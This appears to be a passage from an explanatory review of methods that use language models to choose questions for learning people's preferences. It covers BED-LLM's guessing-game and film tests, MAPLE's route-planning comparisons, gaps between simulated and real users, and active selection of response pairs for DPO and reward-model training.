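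The program measures uncertainty about the answers because there are only a few possible ones. It could instead use the model's probability for each candidate after each possible answer, but a model's probability for a whole paragraph depends on the wording as well as the meaning. This alternative also took 41 hours to play 100 guessing games that BED-LLM finished in two and a half.

### What BED-LLM's experiments found

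In the guessing games, the program had 20 questions to identify one of 100 animals, celebrities or things, without seeing the list. Across six language models, BED-LLM's success rate was 37.4 percentage points higher on average than that of a model that simply asked questions. These are the results for GPT-4o:

| How the program chose questions | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
|---|---|---|---|
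| The model simply asks | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| The model picks from BED-LLM's proposed questions | 70% | 50% | 42% |
| Least predictable answer | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Information gain, without filtering the candidates | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |

Calculating information gain helped only when the belief was sound. Without the filter, GPT-4o did worse on animals and things than when it simply asked questions. Choosing questions by calculated information gain also gave better questions than letting the model choose, even when the candidates were proposed in the same way. BED-LLM took more than five times as long as simply asking.

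The film test was closer to reward learning. Choudhury and colleagues had a language model write a paragraph about the taste of each of 200 real people, based on their ratings. A second model answered questions as if it were that person. After each of five questions, the program recommended ten films, and the second model rated them from 1 to 5.

BED-LLM's recommendations got higher ratings than those of a model that simply asked questions, although the advantage was smaller than in the guessing games. It was clearest when the models asking and answering the questions came from different families. Choosing the question with the least predictable answer was no better than simply asking.

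The program's target was at least five candidate profiles, which represent a person's possible preferences only very coarsely. The filter is also poorly suited to questions with five options. A profile that is irrelevant to a question gives each option a probability of about 0.2, which is the cut-off, so the program could easily drop a correct profile.

### Whether the probabilities are reliable

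BED-LLM relies on the language model to predict how a person with a given profile would answer. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model's stated probabilities match the rest of its behaviour. The researchers inferred a model's belief about a case from many different responses, then checked how much of that belief's predictive power they could recover from one stated probability. They recovered over 90% for the best models and much less for weak ones. A strong model's stated probability is therefore a good summary of its belief, but that belief may still be wrong about people.

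Language models also have trouble combining evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) cites studies in which models gave too much weight to early information and departed from Bayes' rule as evidence accumulated. OPEN avoids this problem by updating its belief outside the language model. BED-LLM partly avoids it by showing the model only the candidate and the question when asking for an answer's probability. When Choudhury and colleagues included the whole conversation, the success rate fell in 13 of 15 comparisons. All the models they tested are now old, and newer ones may be less affected.

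The probabilities can also come from people. *VISTA* (2026) chooses survey questions using statistical models fitted to the answers of earlier respondents. This bases the probabilities on real behaviour, but it works only for questions that other people have already answered.

### Simulated people

The answering model in the film test had a written description of its tastes, which real people don't have. The participant who accepted the .edu address couldn't even state a simple rule correctly. The answering model also rated the films, so any quirk in how it interpreted a profile would affect both the answers and the ratings.

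Simulated users differ from people in other ways. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) notes that language models have trouble sticking to the goals or profiles they are told to adopt. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 real people on 165 tasks in which an AI agent helps a user. The simulated users were too cooperative and too similar to one another, and they gave more positive feedback than people did. Agents also succeeded more often with them. A survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), reports that the measured performance of AI assistants fell substantially when researchers trained simulators on real conversations to make them more realistic.

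How much this matters depends on the subject. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4 could stand in for people when the questions were about articles or email addresses, but not when they concerned stealing bread. OPEN's results are stronger evidence than the film test because they come from real people, though they cover only news articles and one language model.

### Questions that would change the result

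Like other methods based on plain information gain, BED-LLM can waste questions on differences that don't affect the result, such as whether a user likes subtitles when the service has no foreign-language films. When the questions are meant to identify the program a user wants, Choudhury and colleagues suggest avoiding this by using the program's possible outputs as the candidates instead of its code, since many different programs do the same thing.

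Several newer methods score a question by how much the reply should reduce uncertainty. *VISTA* specifies which answers it is meant to predict and picks the question that should provide the most information about them. *CLAIM* (2026) applies a similar idea to vague requests. Several language models answer the request, and the program groups their answers by meaning. The models answer again after a simulated reply to a clarifying question, and the question's score is the fall in entropy across the groups. However, the models could agree on an answer the user doesn't want, and the user might not give the simulated reply.

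*Value of Information* (2026) scores questions as Zhang, Durfee and Singh's robot does, but subtracts a penalty for asking. If the penalty outweighs the value of every question, the agent acts on the information it already has. To calculate the score, the agent needs a measure of how good each possible decision would be for each kind of user.

### Starting with an instruction and comparing trajectories

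Language models can also help with questions about trajectories. In *MAPLE* (Mahmud, Nakamura and Zilberstein, 2024), a driver tells a route planner what matters, for instance that the route should be safe and scenic. A language model turns this into weights for ten concepts, such as speed, safety and scenery. The program repeats this to get several sets of weights *w*ᵢ, then gives more probability to weights that are close to them:

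$$P(w \mid \text{instruction}) \propto e^{-\beta\,\mathbb{E}_i[d(w_i,\, w)]}.$$

Here *d* is the distance between two sets of weights, and β controls how heavily the program relies on the language model. The driver then compares pairs of routes, and each answer updates the belief through the usual Boltzmann model. The driver can also add remarks, such as what kind of car they have.

Mahmud and colleagues tested the value of the instruction with simulated people and randomly chosen comparisons. After five comparisons in a household grid world, these were the results:

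| Source of the starting belief | Correct predictions of new choices | Extra cost of the planned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | 82% | 1.40 |
| Mistral-7B | 92% | 0.67 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 3.90 |

GPT-4o-mini gave badly wrong weights for some instructions. These errors barely affected the predictions, but they made the planned behaviour much worse than it was without a language model. A test that only checks predicted answers could miss such errors.

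MAPLE chooses its questions by ranking pairs of trajectories by uncertainty. It then goes down the list and asks a language model whether the person could answer a question about each pair. In the route-planning test, the simulated driver couldn't answer if the routes were too similar in the respects that mattered most. The driver could answer about 64% of all possible questions but only 43% of those chosen by ranking alone. Screening with the language model raised this to 58% and led to better predictions. Even the best screening model recognised only 62% of the unanswerable questions.

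The ranking formula probably causes much of this difficulty. For each candidate, it takes one minus the probability of the more likely answer, then averages the results. Like volume removal, it therefore gives its highest score to a choice between identical trajectories. Information gain would avoid many of these questions without a language model's help.

People may also skip a question for reasons unrelated to how similar the options are. *Dynamic Question Design for Efficient Estimation of Aggregate Human Preferences* (2026) therefore adjusts a question's information gain for the chance that the person will answer it.

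### Choosing responses to compare

Developers also use comparisons to train language models. A person or another model picks the better of two responses to a prompt, and a reward model learns to predict these choices. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a reward model. A prompt can have many responses, so developers have to decide which two to compare.

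*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested an active method on models with up to 7 billion parameters. The method chose the prompts where the model was least certain what to write, then the pairs of responses with the largest predicted difference in reward. It had no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. However, when the researchers trained the small model Gemma-2B to be harmless, some runs with random pairs badly damaged its general abilities, while the active method avoided this.

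Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared more ways of choosing pairs, with responses from 30 language models. They used the resulting data both to fine-tune a language model with DPO and to train a separate reward model. The table shows the improvement in benchmark scores over the starting model:

| How the program chose each pair | Fine-tuned model | Reward model |
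|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Two responses that might be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| One response from a small model, one from a large model | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Choosing the most uncertain comparisons produced a worse fine-tuned model than choosing at random. It improved the reward model by 0.019, just below the 0.02 that Melikidze and colleagues count as significant. Looking for pairs with a large gap in quality beat random choice on both measures. Models fine-tuned on 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs did better than those trained on 60,000 random pairs.

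Oh and colleagues also chose pairs with large predicted gaps but did not see the same benefit. One likely reason is that all their responses came from the model they were training, so the responses in each pair were probably more alike than those from 30 different models.

Both studies used language models as judges, and most of the benchmarks measured general abilities such as mathematics and following instructions. Active choice can improve these abilities without revealing anything about what a particular person wants. The method in the last row of the table, which produced the best fine-tuned model and the worst reward model, doesn't need a judge because it assumes that the large model's response is always better.
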